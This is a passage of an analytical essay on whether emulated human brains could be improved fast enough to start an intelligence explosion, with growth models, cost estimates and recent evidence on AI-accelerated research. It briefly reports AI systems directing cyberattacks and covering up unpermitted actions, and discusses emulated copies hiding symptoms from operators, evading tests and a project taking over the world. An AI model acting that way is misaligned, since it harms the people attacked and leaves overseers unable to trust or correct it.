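Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and are all variations on one theme, while old programs use many languages and structures. He added that whole scientific disciplines exist to describe the brain. His main argument was that a brain organises itself, using experience to build its detailed structure from general principles that contain far less information. An engineer would therefore need to learn only the principles. As evidence of modularity, he cited implants that use a few hundred electrodes to read brain signals and move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Hanson answered that this was a single piece of evidence, and that nobody knew whether brains were more modular than ordinary software or whether their parts were all written in the same "language".

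Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, described the midbrain and the parts below it as tangled and fixed in detail by the genes, but he thought the cortex probably ran one fairly uniform algorithm throughout. In a later message, he argued that an AI designer can ignore the tangled parts because they deal with functions such as moving the gut. He guessed that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence might have taken as little as 9 kilobytes of genetic code. Hanson thought that even 100 megabytes of tangled code could take a very long time to figure out, and that a small part of the brain might delay the work even if the rest was simple.

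Experience with artificial neural networks supports both of them. The code that trains a language model is short and uses a few general principles, and its developers could write it without understanding the brainstem. But the trained network contains billions of numbers that they can't fully explain. A short recipe for growing a mind would therefore be much more helpful for growing a new one than for altering an adult brain that had already been organising itself for forty years.

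### A better copy is only a closer copy

Chalmers has a related doubt. He calls a method of making AI extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent minds, and he thinks emulation may not be extendible, though the other methods probably are. If programmers write an AI by hand, they can improve it, as they can almost any program. If an AI learns from data, its developers can give it a better learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. If it comes from artificial evolution, in which a computer varies programs and keeps the best, they can improve how the computer varies and selects the programs.

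Emulation has no comparable next step. If the first copy of a mathematician makes twice as many mistakes as she does, a finer scan might bring it up to her level. After that, more detail would only make the copy reproduce her mistakes more accurately.

Chalmers also considers the possibility that humans are at a "local maximum", with no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. He thinks there is little reason to believe this. But he was asking whether people could ever create more intelligent systems by any method, which is a much weaker claim than that they could do it by altering a copied brain. A better kind of mind might be possible even if small changes to a human brain could never produce it. If the increase in intelligence has to come from another method, artificial evolution is an obvious candidate.

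### Trial and error instead of understanding

Human brains evolved without anyone understanding how they work, so perhaps engineers could improve an emulation without understanding it either. They would take a snapshot of the emulation, make a thousand copies, and alter each one slightly. They would then give every copy the same tests and use the best one as the starting point for the next round. Sotala imagines doing this with thousands or even millions of copies. Shulman suggests basing the alterations on the effects of drugs, surgery and genetic changes, which should be more likely to help than random changes.

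Changing synapses one at a time would be hopeless, because there are 170 trillion of them and hardly any would make a noticeable difference alone. Engineers would do better to vary settings that many cells share, such as how easily one type of neuron fires or how quickly one type of receptor recovers. They could write these changes down as a short list and try combining the successful ones, though changes that help individually might do harm together.

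Smigrodzki estimated that experiments inside a computer would be about 10,000 times faster and cheaper than experiments on animals. Altering a mouse, observing the effects and planning the next change takes between six months and a couple of years, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. His estimate may hold for a small simulated circuit, but testing whether a change makes a copy better at research takes longer. If each copy ran at five times human speed and needed 30 days of subjective time to show whether it had improved, a round would take six days. That is only about 30 times faster than a six-month experiment on mice.

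An emulation might survive these changes without benefiting from them. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove half of their brain in childhood, but improving a brain is much harder, and natural selection has already acted on a vast number of brains. The best hope is that brains evolved under constraints that don't apply to an emulation. Our ancestors' brains had to run on about 20 watts, fit through the birth canal and survive infections. A change that required more energy than a hunter-gatherer could get from food might still help an emulation, which can be supplied with more electricity.

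Trial and error would also differ from evolution, because evolution changes the genes that control how a brain grows, while these engineers would be changing a brain that has finished growing. They could make the neurons of an adult cortex more excitable, but they could not change how the cortex had developed.

### What a thousand copies would gain

We can estimate how much one round of selection would achieve. Let σ be the standard deviation of true research ability among the altered copies, and suppose that ability and test scores both follow a bell curve. The winner's expected gain over the original is then

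r × m × σ − d,

where m is the number of standard deviations by which the best test score exceeds the average score, r is the correlation between test scores and true ability, and d is how far the average altered copy falls below the original.

With 1,000 copies, m is about 3.2. If the test were perfect, the winner would be 3.2σ better than the average copy. If the correlation between test scores and research ability is only 0.5, because scores also reflect luck and skills that don't matter in research, the winner's true advantage is about 1.6σ.

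| Copies tested | Best score above the average | True advantage if r = 0.5 | True advantage if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 0.8σ | 1.2σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 1.3σ | 2.0σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 1.6σ | 2.6σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 2.4σ | 3.9σ |

Improving the test so that its correlation with what it is meant to measure rises from 0.5 to 0.8 helps more than testing a thousand times as many copies.

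These advantages are relative to the average altered copy, which is probably worse than the original. If the alterations lower the average by one σ, the winner is about 0.6σ better than the original. If they lower it by two σ, the winner is 0.4σ worse, and the experimenters might not notice unless they tested unaltered copies too.

The size of σ matters just as much. Small alterations might leave the copies so alike that σ is only two IQ points, which would make 1.6σ about three points. Larger alterations would make the copies differ more but would also damage more of them. The bell curve may also overestimate the best copies. If most changes do harm and the few helpful ones help only a little, the best copies will be much closer to the average than in the table.

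At the prices used earlier, a single round of testing would cost about $5.8 billion, whether the 1,000 copies ran all at once or in batches. Each copy needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so running them all at once would take 20 million, about half of the world's forecast AI computing capacity at the end of 2026. The 30-day test would then take six days. With enough hardware for only 20 copies at a time, the experimenters would need 50 batches and 300 days.

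They could save most of this by testing in stages. An hour of mental life costs about $8,000, so a one-hour test of all 1,000 copies would cost $8 million. If it exposed obvious problems in 900 of them, the full test of the remaining 100 would cost about $580 million and take 30 days with 20 copies at a time.

Snapshots could improve the tests too. Psychologists can't give a person the same test twice without the first attempt affecting the second, but an operator can restart a copy from a snapshot taken before it saw the questions. Averaging the scores from several runs would remove much of the luck, but it would not fix a test that measures the wrong ability. Chalmers observes that intelligence, depending on how it is measured, might correlate closely with the capacity to calculate and less closely with wisdom. An intelligence explosion depends on the ability to improve minds, and the only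 convincing test of that ability is to let each copy spend months or years trying.

### Damage that a test would miss

An altered copy might do well for a month and then deteriorate. For example, making neurons more excitable could sharpen a copy's attention at first and cause seizures later. Sotala recognises this danger and suggests intensive tests over a long period, but these soon become expensive. Suppose an alteration causes a breakdown after an average of two years of mental life, with the same risk every day. A 30-day test would catch it in only about 4 percent of copies. Watching one copy for two years of its life would take almost five months at five times human speed and cost about $140 million.

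Some of the damage might be unlike any known illness. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, incorrect rules for how synapses change could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can enter, with unpredictable consequences. An engineer who deliberately changed those rules to speed up learning would run the same risk. Doctors can often recognise a drug's side effects because other patients have had them, but there would be no earlier cases to compare with the first emulation to develop a new disorder.

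The copies might also hide their symptoms. If a copy knows that the operators will delete every copy except the experiment's winner, it has a strong reason not to report that it has started to hear voices. Selection would then unintentionally favour the copies that conceal their problems best. The members of Shulman's superorganisms accept deletion for the good of the group, so they would have less motive to lie, as long as the alterations left their loyalty intact.

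### Changes in what a copy wants

Value drift is an unintended change in what a mind wants, caused by changes to how it works. It's a serious danger for a copied brain because nobody knows how a brain represents its values. Engineers who adjust a receptor to improve the copy's concentration can't check whether they have also changed its kindness, since they don't know which synapses kindness depends on. The same receptor may well affect both. Antidepressants, for example, act on chemical signals that many parts of the brain use, and they can change people's emotional responses as well as relieve depression.

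Selection can cause drift even if each alteration is harmless. Suppose ruthless copies do slightly better on the tests because they ignore requests for help, and ruthlessness has a 0.2 correlation with test scores. The top scorer among 1,000 copies will then be, on average, about 0.65 standard deviations more ruthless than the rest. Ten such rounds would add up to a shift of about 6.5 standard deviations if the copies varied as much each time, even though no single round would look alarming.

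A mind that edits its own motives could also make it seem to itself that it is achieving its goals when it isn't, which Sotala calls wireheading. He gives the example of an upload that is distressed because its friends are dying, and relieves the distress by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards it sees no reason to undo the change. An operator could restore the earlier mind from a snapshot, but the deluded upload would not ask for this.

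Sotala mentions that a mind might try to prove mathematically that a change leaves its goals intact, or might test altered copies first. Nobody can write down a person's goals precisely enough for a proof, so a brain copy would have to rely on tests. Operators could stage situations in which an altered copy has to choose between its work and a friend, and compare its choice with an unaltered copy's. These tests would show only how the copy behaves in situations the operators had thought of, while its intelligence was still close to theirs. A copy that could guess the purpose of a test would be harder to test.

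Another precaution is to go slowly. Operators could make one small improvement, then give the cleverer copies several years to study how brains represent values before making another. They could also stop after a few rounds and have those copies work on a safer way to build more intelligent minds. But this requires everyone who can alter copies to show the same restraint. Shulman expects the opposite in an unregulated market. If an alteration makes copies more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, he expects companies that refuse it to lose business to those that accept it.

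*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that we should accept changes in digital minds' values if they are similar in style and degree to the changes humans would have gone through anyway. People's values change a lot over a few centuries, and few of us wish our ancestors had prevented it. This is a reasonable defence of copies that change their minds through experience and argument, but a poor one of a copy that has lost its compassion because somebody adjusted a receptor, since human values have not usually changed in that way.

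A brain copy at least begins with human values, so small errors might leave it caring about most of what people care about. But human values include a desire for power, and some people enjoy cruelty. An alteration that removed compassion and left ambition untouched would produce a dangerous mind, even if most of its original values survived.

### The copies that fail

Shulman expects that most experimental alterations would leave emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill". He considers the ability to delete the failures and reuse their hardware essential to the approach. If 900 out of 1,000 copies fail, then on one view the experimenters have made 900 people ill and killed them to improve one.

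Whether this description is right depends on whether emulations have minds. Chalmers argues that a system which reproduces the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its behaviour, would also reproduce the important inner aspects of a mind. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a successful emulation might have no mind or intelligence. Experimenters who side with Searle and Block would take a considerable risk of making someone suffer, because a copy in pain would behave exactly as a person in pain does.

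Consent would help only up to a point. The person scanned might agree to everything in advance, and each copy would remember agreeing. But volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, and an altered copy that begged the operators to stop would have the same claim to be heard. The copy might also be too confused to decide whether to continue. Requiring consent would also select for people who don't mind creating and deleting hundreds of damaged versions of themselves. Such people are probably unusual in other ways, and their copies would be the ones that became more powerful.

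The experimenters could pause failed copies instead of deleting them, in the hope that someone would later learn to repair them. Storing 1,000 complete snapshots would cost about $32 million a month, although copies of the same brain share so much data that a compressed archive should be much cheaper. The experimenters could also test alterations on emulated animals first. Tests on an emulated mouse can show whether a change causes seizures or destroys memory, though not whether it makes someone a better physicist.

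### How AI developers improve models they cannot explain

AI developers have already shown that people can improve a mind-like system without understanding it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a research team at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent years trying to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them down into parts that people could interpret and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both companies' models kept improving while researchers only partly understood how they worked.

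This refutes the general claim that nobody can improve a mind without knowing how it works. But AI developers have a better method than making random changes and keeping the best. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output. It then works backwards through the network once to calculate, for each of billions of connections, whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have reduced the error. This takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards. The program adjusts all the connections a little and moves on to the next example. By contrast, picking the best of 1,000 altered brains gives about ten bits of information, just enough to identify which copy was best.

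Engineers could try to train an emulation in the same way, since it is a program, by calculating how each synapse affects its answers. Spikes make this difficult because a neuron either fires or doesn't, and a tiny change in a synapse usually doesn't affect which happens. Researchers who train small spiking networks get around this by treating the jump between not firing and firing as a smooth slope. Chaos is a harder problem, because the effects of a tiny change grow so fast that the calculated adjustments would soon become useless.

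The calculation also needs a record of what the brain has just done. Saving one four-byte number for each neuron at each of the ten thousand steps in a second would fill 3.4 petabytes, about twice the memory of the 20,000 chips that run the emulation. Programmers could save less and recalculate the rest, but that would take more time.

Even if the method worked, the engineers would have to decide what to train the copy to do. Language models start by predicting the next word in huge collections of text and later practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Engineers could give a copy the same mathematical problems and adjust its synapses whenever it got one wrong. But because the same synapses serve many purposes, the copy might become brilliant at solving problems while losing its memories, judgement or affection for its family. AI developers have had this kind of trouble too.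 Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Some of the tools that developers use to investigate such behaviour might help with brain copies. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Such tools can reveal things that a model doesn't put into words, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A similar translator for an emulation might detect that a copy was hiding that it heard voices, or had stopped caring about its colleagues. Researchers would have to train the translator on many hours of one brain's activity, at $8,000 per subjective hour, and altering the brain might change what that activity meant.

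A brain copy can learn by studying, as people do. Shulman suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and using the most successful as the template for the next generation. The teachers wouldn't need to know how the brain learns, and a bad course is much less likely than a bad drug to cause mental illness. This could produce superbly educated copies, but it couldn't take them beyond what that particular brain is able to learn. An AI developer who reaches the limits of one network can train a larger one from scratch.

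To do the same with a brain, engineers would have to simulate its growth from an embryo and then bring it up. A scan of an adult doesn't contain the rules of development, so they would have to discover those separately. Twenty years of growing up would take four years at five times human speed and cost about $1.4 billion in hardware. The engineers could change the rules and start again, which would make this an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. Each attempt would also create a child, and most of the early changes would probably harm that child.

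## Whether the gains would compound

If engineers found a way to run an emulation on half as many chips, they could expand a group of 20 copies to 40 on the same hardware, and from then on the group would do research about twice as fast. This is a one-time gain, and the gains compound only if the larger group finds the next saving sooner than the smaller group found the first.

The gains would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the workforce of copies grew faster than the difficulty of the research. Each time the copies halve the computing power needed to run one of them, twice as many can run on the same hardware. If the second halving takes one and a half times as much research as the first, the larger workforce finishes it sooner, and later halvings come faster still if the difficulty keeps rising at that rate. If it takes twice as much research, they finish it in the same time.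 If it takes four times as much, they need twice as long, and the next halving takes twice as long again.

### Shulman's growth model

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described this process with three quantities. The research stock, s, is the number of researcher-years that the project has spent on improving its emulation. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing equipment it has, and the efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project has h × e researchers at work, so its research stock grows at the rate

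ds/dt = h·e(s).

Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run and lets e depend on s, without saying how. A simple choice is e = c·s^a, where c is a constant and a is the returns exponent. Doubling the research stock then multiplies efficiency by 2^a, which is 1.4 for an exponent of 0.5, 2 for an exponent of 1, and 4 for an exponent of 2. If the stock starts at s0, the equation has these solutions:

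- For a below 1, s(t) = (s0^(1−a) + (1−a)hct)^(1/(1−a)). The stock grows for ever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.
- For a equal to 1, s(t) = s0·exp(hct). Growth is exponential, with a doubling every 0.69/(hc) years.
- For a above 1, the first formula still holds, but the bracket now shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero at t* = s0^(1−a)/((a−1)hc), and the stock becomes infinite.

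The table shows what this means for a project whose first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Returns exponent | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 years | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With an exponent of 2, the model reaches infinity after 3.4 years. A real project would first run into some limit that the equation leaves out.

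Most of a brain copy's digital advantages only change the product hc. Running every copy twice as fast on the same chips would double c. A better memory that made each copy 50 percent more productive would multiply c by 1.5, and buying more chips would raise h. Each of these changes shortens all the times in a row of the table by the same factor, but none moves the project to another row. An advantage could do that only if it became more useful as the research stock grew. Better recall might become more useful to some extent, since there would be more to recall, but nobody has measured the effect.

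### Ten times the hardware

Shulman thought the amount of hardware could determine whether the gains would compound. He wrote that steady doubling would require e to be a very specific function of s, and a different one for each amount of hardware. With much less hardware, improvement would become very slow, and with ten times more there would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". A reader replied that he wasn't sure how to interpret this and asked for equations.

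Shulman's scenario begins when a copy's thinking costs no more than a skilled human's. At $200 an hour, it would cost one-fortieth of the earlier estimate for today's chips. One percent of the world's AI chips could then do the work of 4,000 researchers, and 10 percent could do the work of 40,000. The project might have used 10,000 researcher-years to get this far, such as 2,000 people working for five years.

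| Returns exponent | With 4,000 researchers | With 40,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Efficiency doubles in 5 years, and each later doubling takes twice as long | Efficiency doubles in 6 months, and each later doubling takes twice as long |
| 1 | Efficiency doubles every 21 months | Efficiency doubles every 9 weeks |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 5 years | Infinite after 6 months |

Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it doesn't change whether growth slows over time. Shulman is right that a specific doubling time requires a different function for each amount of hardware, but steady doubling at some rate requires only an exponent of 1, however much hardware there is.

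This distinction might not matter much to the rest of the world. With an exponent of 1, the larger project would become 55 times as efficient in its first year, while the smaller one would improve by only 49 percent. The larger gain would be explosive in the ordinary sense of the word. If that is all Shulman meant, his claim holds whenever the returns are reasonably good.

Extra hardware can change the kind of growth only if the model has a threshold. Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and a tenth of the research stock becomes useless every year because designs change. If a project's researchers add 4 percent a year to the stock, it shrinks and the project gradually stalls. With ten times the hardware they add 40 percent, so the stock grows at an accelerating rate. These are the crawl and the explosion that Shulman described. A threshold could also arise if the exponent varied, so that a project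 had to get through a long stretch of poor returns before reaching easier discoveries.

The hardware could also grow during the process. Shulman expected a project to sell its copies' work, such as music, games and books, and to spend the profits on improving the copies. If every tenfold gain in efficiency let the project triple its hardware, an exponent of 0.7 would in effect rise to just over 1. However, this growth would help a small project as well as a large one, so a head start in hardware would again only make the acceleration start sooner.

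Shulman imagined a government taking over its country's server farms and running many millions of copies from the start. Renting all the world's AI chips at about $2 an hour each would cost roughly $80 million an hour. If each copy cost $200 an hour to run, the same money would pay for 400,000 of them. Running many millions would require cheaper copies or many more chips. The model also assumes that ten times as many researchers do ten times as much research. If duplicated work meant they did only about three times as much, growth would accelerate only if the exponent were above 2.

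### Faster minds that design faster chips

In the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, minds design faster computers and then run on them. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea of runaway growth in AI to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it a simple form. If computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

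Chip manufacturing would limit this speedup, because a silicon wafer spends around three months in the factory however fast the designer thinks. Suppose a two-year doubling consists of 21 months of design and 3 months of manufacturing, and each doubling in speed halves the design time. The next doubling takes 13.5 months and the one after that 8.25, approaching a minimum of 3 months, so the speed explosion turns into exponential growth. A doubling every three months would still be a 16-fold gain each year, but a new generation of chips usually needs several trial runs and often a new factory.

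Physics sets further limits. At a million times human speed, one step of the simulation would last a tenth of a nanosecond, and light travels only three centimetres in that time. Thousands of chips would not fit into that space, so most signals would arrive late. Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An emulation that performs 10^19 operations a second and erases 100 bits in each would need at least 3 watts, while 20,000 H100s use about 14 million watts. Conventional computers could therefore become at most about five million times more efficient, which is 22 doublings. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the designers would use up all 22 within four years.

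### Research that has to wait

Faster thinking would not shorten the wait for experiments or factories. If an emulated research group spends a fifth of its time waiting for them, Amdahl's law, which also limits simulators, implies that thinking ten times faster would make its projects 3.6 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times faster would make them 4.8 times as fast. However fast the group thinks, its projects cannot go more than five times as fast as before.

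Fixed waits, unlike a change in hc, alter the kind of growth. When waiting takes up nearly all the time, the group completes a fixed number of projects a year, and its research stock grows linearly whatever the exponent. To prevent this, the waits would have to shrink along with the thinking time. Some would, since a 30-day test of an altered copy takes less clock time if the copy runs faster. But the neurons that researchers grow to study plasticity would still need one to three months to mature.

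The limit of five applies only if researchers keep working the same way. If thinking took almost no time, they would plan each experiment more carefully, replace some with simulations and run others at the same time.

Even people close to AI research disagree about how much such limits matter in the field. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a rise in employee productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, arguing that making researchers work 40 times faster would much more than double the rate of progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a doubling from a 40-fold speed-up implies a power of about 0.19, and a hundredfold speed-up would make progress only 2.4 times as fast.

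### Easy savings and hard ones

Shulman was answering a scenario Hanson published the same month. Hanson expected the engineers of the first working emulation to try many shortcuts, checking each time that the copy stayed sane. At first they would easily make it cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Further savings would quickly become hard to find, and most would come from many small improvements. In the model's terms, the exponent would start high and then drop.

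Hanson expected the whole economy to settle into a faster rate of growth, as it had after farming and industry arrived. He thought there would be many ways to reorganise minds, but that people would find the easy ones first, and his experience in AI suggested that the rest would be very hard. He did not rule out a further acceleration within a few years.

Yudkowsky thought the savings in this scenario would be harder to achieve than Hanson assumed. He doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding it well enough to write an AI from scratch. He argued that people who could make those savings without driving the copy insane could also make it more intelligent. Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings relative to a first emulation, which would probably include far more detail than it needed.

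Hanson's answer is reasonable but doesn't apply well to an emulation on 20,000 H100s, because that estimate already leaves out a lot. Suppose the simplest neuron models are good enough and the computer stores one bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, with no record of which neurons it joins. That would still take 21 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 270 H100s, which is only 75 times fewer chips. To go further on the same chips, engineers would have to leave out most of the synapses or replace parts of the brain with simpler programs. They would then need to know what those parts do, as Yudkowsky said.

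The two also disagreed about whether past progress is a guide to future progress. Yudkowsky argued that a faster process can break the pattern set by a slower one. He illustrated this with an imaginary dialogue, set when brains were new, in which a sceptic insists that evolution needs millions of years to produce complex designs and that brains will hardly do better. The believer in the dialogue says that brains have been getting steadily larger, which does not look like diminishing returns, but the sceptic attributes this growth to sexual selection.

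Larger brains must have benefited our ancestors on balance, so evolution evidently had not run out of useful changes. But this is weak evidence about whether gains in intelligence would compound, because a larger brain did not make natural selection any better at improving brains further.

Yudkowsky thought the effect would be much stronger once minds improved the process that improves minds. Hanson agreed that such innovations might be bigger than average, but thought their importance depended on many other things. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who correctly saw that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team had a burst of productivity but didn't turn it into lasting success.

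Shulman suggested that if copies could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then divide into a million workers, they could surely write a superhuman AI from scratch within a month. Hanson answered that his own scenario deliberately left out other forms of AI. Shulman's example needs copies that run about 110,000 times faster than people, while today's chips could hardly run them at ten times human speed.

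Much of the argument was about whether one project could take over the world, which is a separate question from whether growth would accelerate. Hanson expected the leading project to be no more than a year ahead and its discoveries to leak to competitors. Shulman replied that copies with the same aims could keep secrets and cooperate better than any human organisation. If Hanson was right about leaks, an explosion could still happen, but many groups would take part.

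### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that runaway growth is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't provided strong enough evidence for it. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in finite time, a strong assumption. They expect friction to slow the growth into an S-curve long before that, though they say nobody knows when this would happen for AI that automates AI research.

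Besides raising the bottlenecks and physical limits already described, Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the standard example, the number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This is strong evidence that the work got harder, but not that the exponent is below 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled more than 20 times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, or an exponent of about 5. No explosion followed because better chips did not produce more chip designers, who were people that companies had to hire and train at the usual pace. If the designers had been emulations running on those chips, each new generation of chips would have allowed more of them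 to work, and factories would probably have become the main limit.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Chess programs have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady pace. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning about tenfold, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. To judge whether an intelligence explosion could happen, one would need to know how much sooner a better mind makes the next discovery, which a chess rating does not measure.

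### Estimates of the returns exponent

Nobody can measure the exponent for emulations, because none exist. For AI software, researchers estimate it from past progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a common method of dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the resources spent on AI research. If efficiency doubles twice while those resources double once, the exponent is 2. This estimate already accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, because it compares results directly with resources.

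Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. Hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year and investment in it grows about 2.5-fold, so total computing power grows almost fourfold. If the computing power that companies use for research grows at the same rate, the exponent is roughly between 0.8 and 1.4. Counting researchers as a resource too would raise the exponent if their number grew more slowly than computing power.

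In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden modeled AI that automates its own software research, using a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They concluded that such AI would probably compress three years of progress into one, but gave only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress ten years into one. The same year, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether AI companies can make up for a lack of computing power with more researchers. One version of their analysis suggested that they can, but a version that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models suggested that more researchers would hardly help.

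Past estimates may also be too high. Davidson explains that some new algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. AI companies have enlarged their training runs every year, so part of the apparent gain from a new algorithm comes from using it on a larger scale. That part would disappear in a software explosion with fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before the scale has changed much.

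With an exponent so close to 1, even a small correction could matter. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company measures a yearly efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold, but only 2.5-fold at a fixed scale. That would reduce an exponent of 1.2 to about 0.9, so growth would fade instead of accelerating. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Is AI research already accelerating?

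AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the process Shulman imagined for emulations has a real counterpart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents help its own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

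Other measures also show large gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated that researchers therefore more than doubled their output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI tools had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

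These gains show that better AI speeds up AI research. In Shulman's model, they raise hc. They also compound only if progress keeps accelerating when resources do not grow.

The most striking recent evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict OpenAI code they had not seen. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each point. Perplexity fell by 2 percent a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by 14 percent a year, about seven times as fast (its logarithm fell by 0.022 a year, then by 0.156).

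This pattern could come from compounding growth or from a company catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and unused computing power at once. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas it should get steeper if AI's contribution to research is compounding.

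Loss also measures only part of what a model can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note about two broader measures of ability that show no matching break. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

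Those broader measures did speed up earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration around the time of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its index from one set of unusual programming tasks showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. The speed of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Both speedups could have come from the same new training method, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

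Outsiders can't easily check these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence, but before publication Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. So far, the public record clearly shows that AI research has become faster, but not that each gain brings the next one sooner.

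### From AI to brain copies

An emulated engineer would have an advantage over today's AI agents because it could do every part of the job that the original could do at a computer. An agent that can do only some research tasks still needs people to do the rest, and their work becomes the bottleneck. Even if OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of the tasks that involve writing code to run models, an emulation of the person who normally writes that code would not fail that often.

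The returns would probably be worse for brain copies than for AI. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the models account for about a third of the total gain. A brain copy is already trained, so better training data would help it only as better textbooks help a person. If only a third of the progress in AI had an equivalent for emulations, an exponent of 1.2 would shrink to 0.4.

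Efficiency gains would also run out sooner for an emulation than for other AI. AI developers can train a smaller model to imitate a finished one, but an imitation of a brain copy might not keep its ability to learn. The 75-fold reduction to about 270 chips is just over six doublings of efficiency. If the first doubling took a year and the exponent were 2, each doubling would be faster than the last, and a project would complete them all in about three years. It could then run 1,500 copies on the chips that once ran 20. At five times human speed, those copies would do the work of about 7,500 people. For the gains to continue, the copies would need better hardware or a way to make themselves more intelligent.

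## Whether other AI would come first

A brain copy could start an intelligence explosion only if no other AI had started one first. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which already helps speed up its own development.

Modellers need not only a map of a brain's wiring but also recordings of its neurons at work, which they can make only in a living animal. As of the 2025 report, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

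### From worms to humans

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Simulated | Behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten whole nervous systems | 136 neurons and a body | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, simplified | Feeding and grooming responses |
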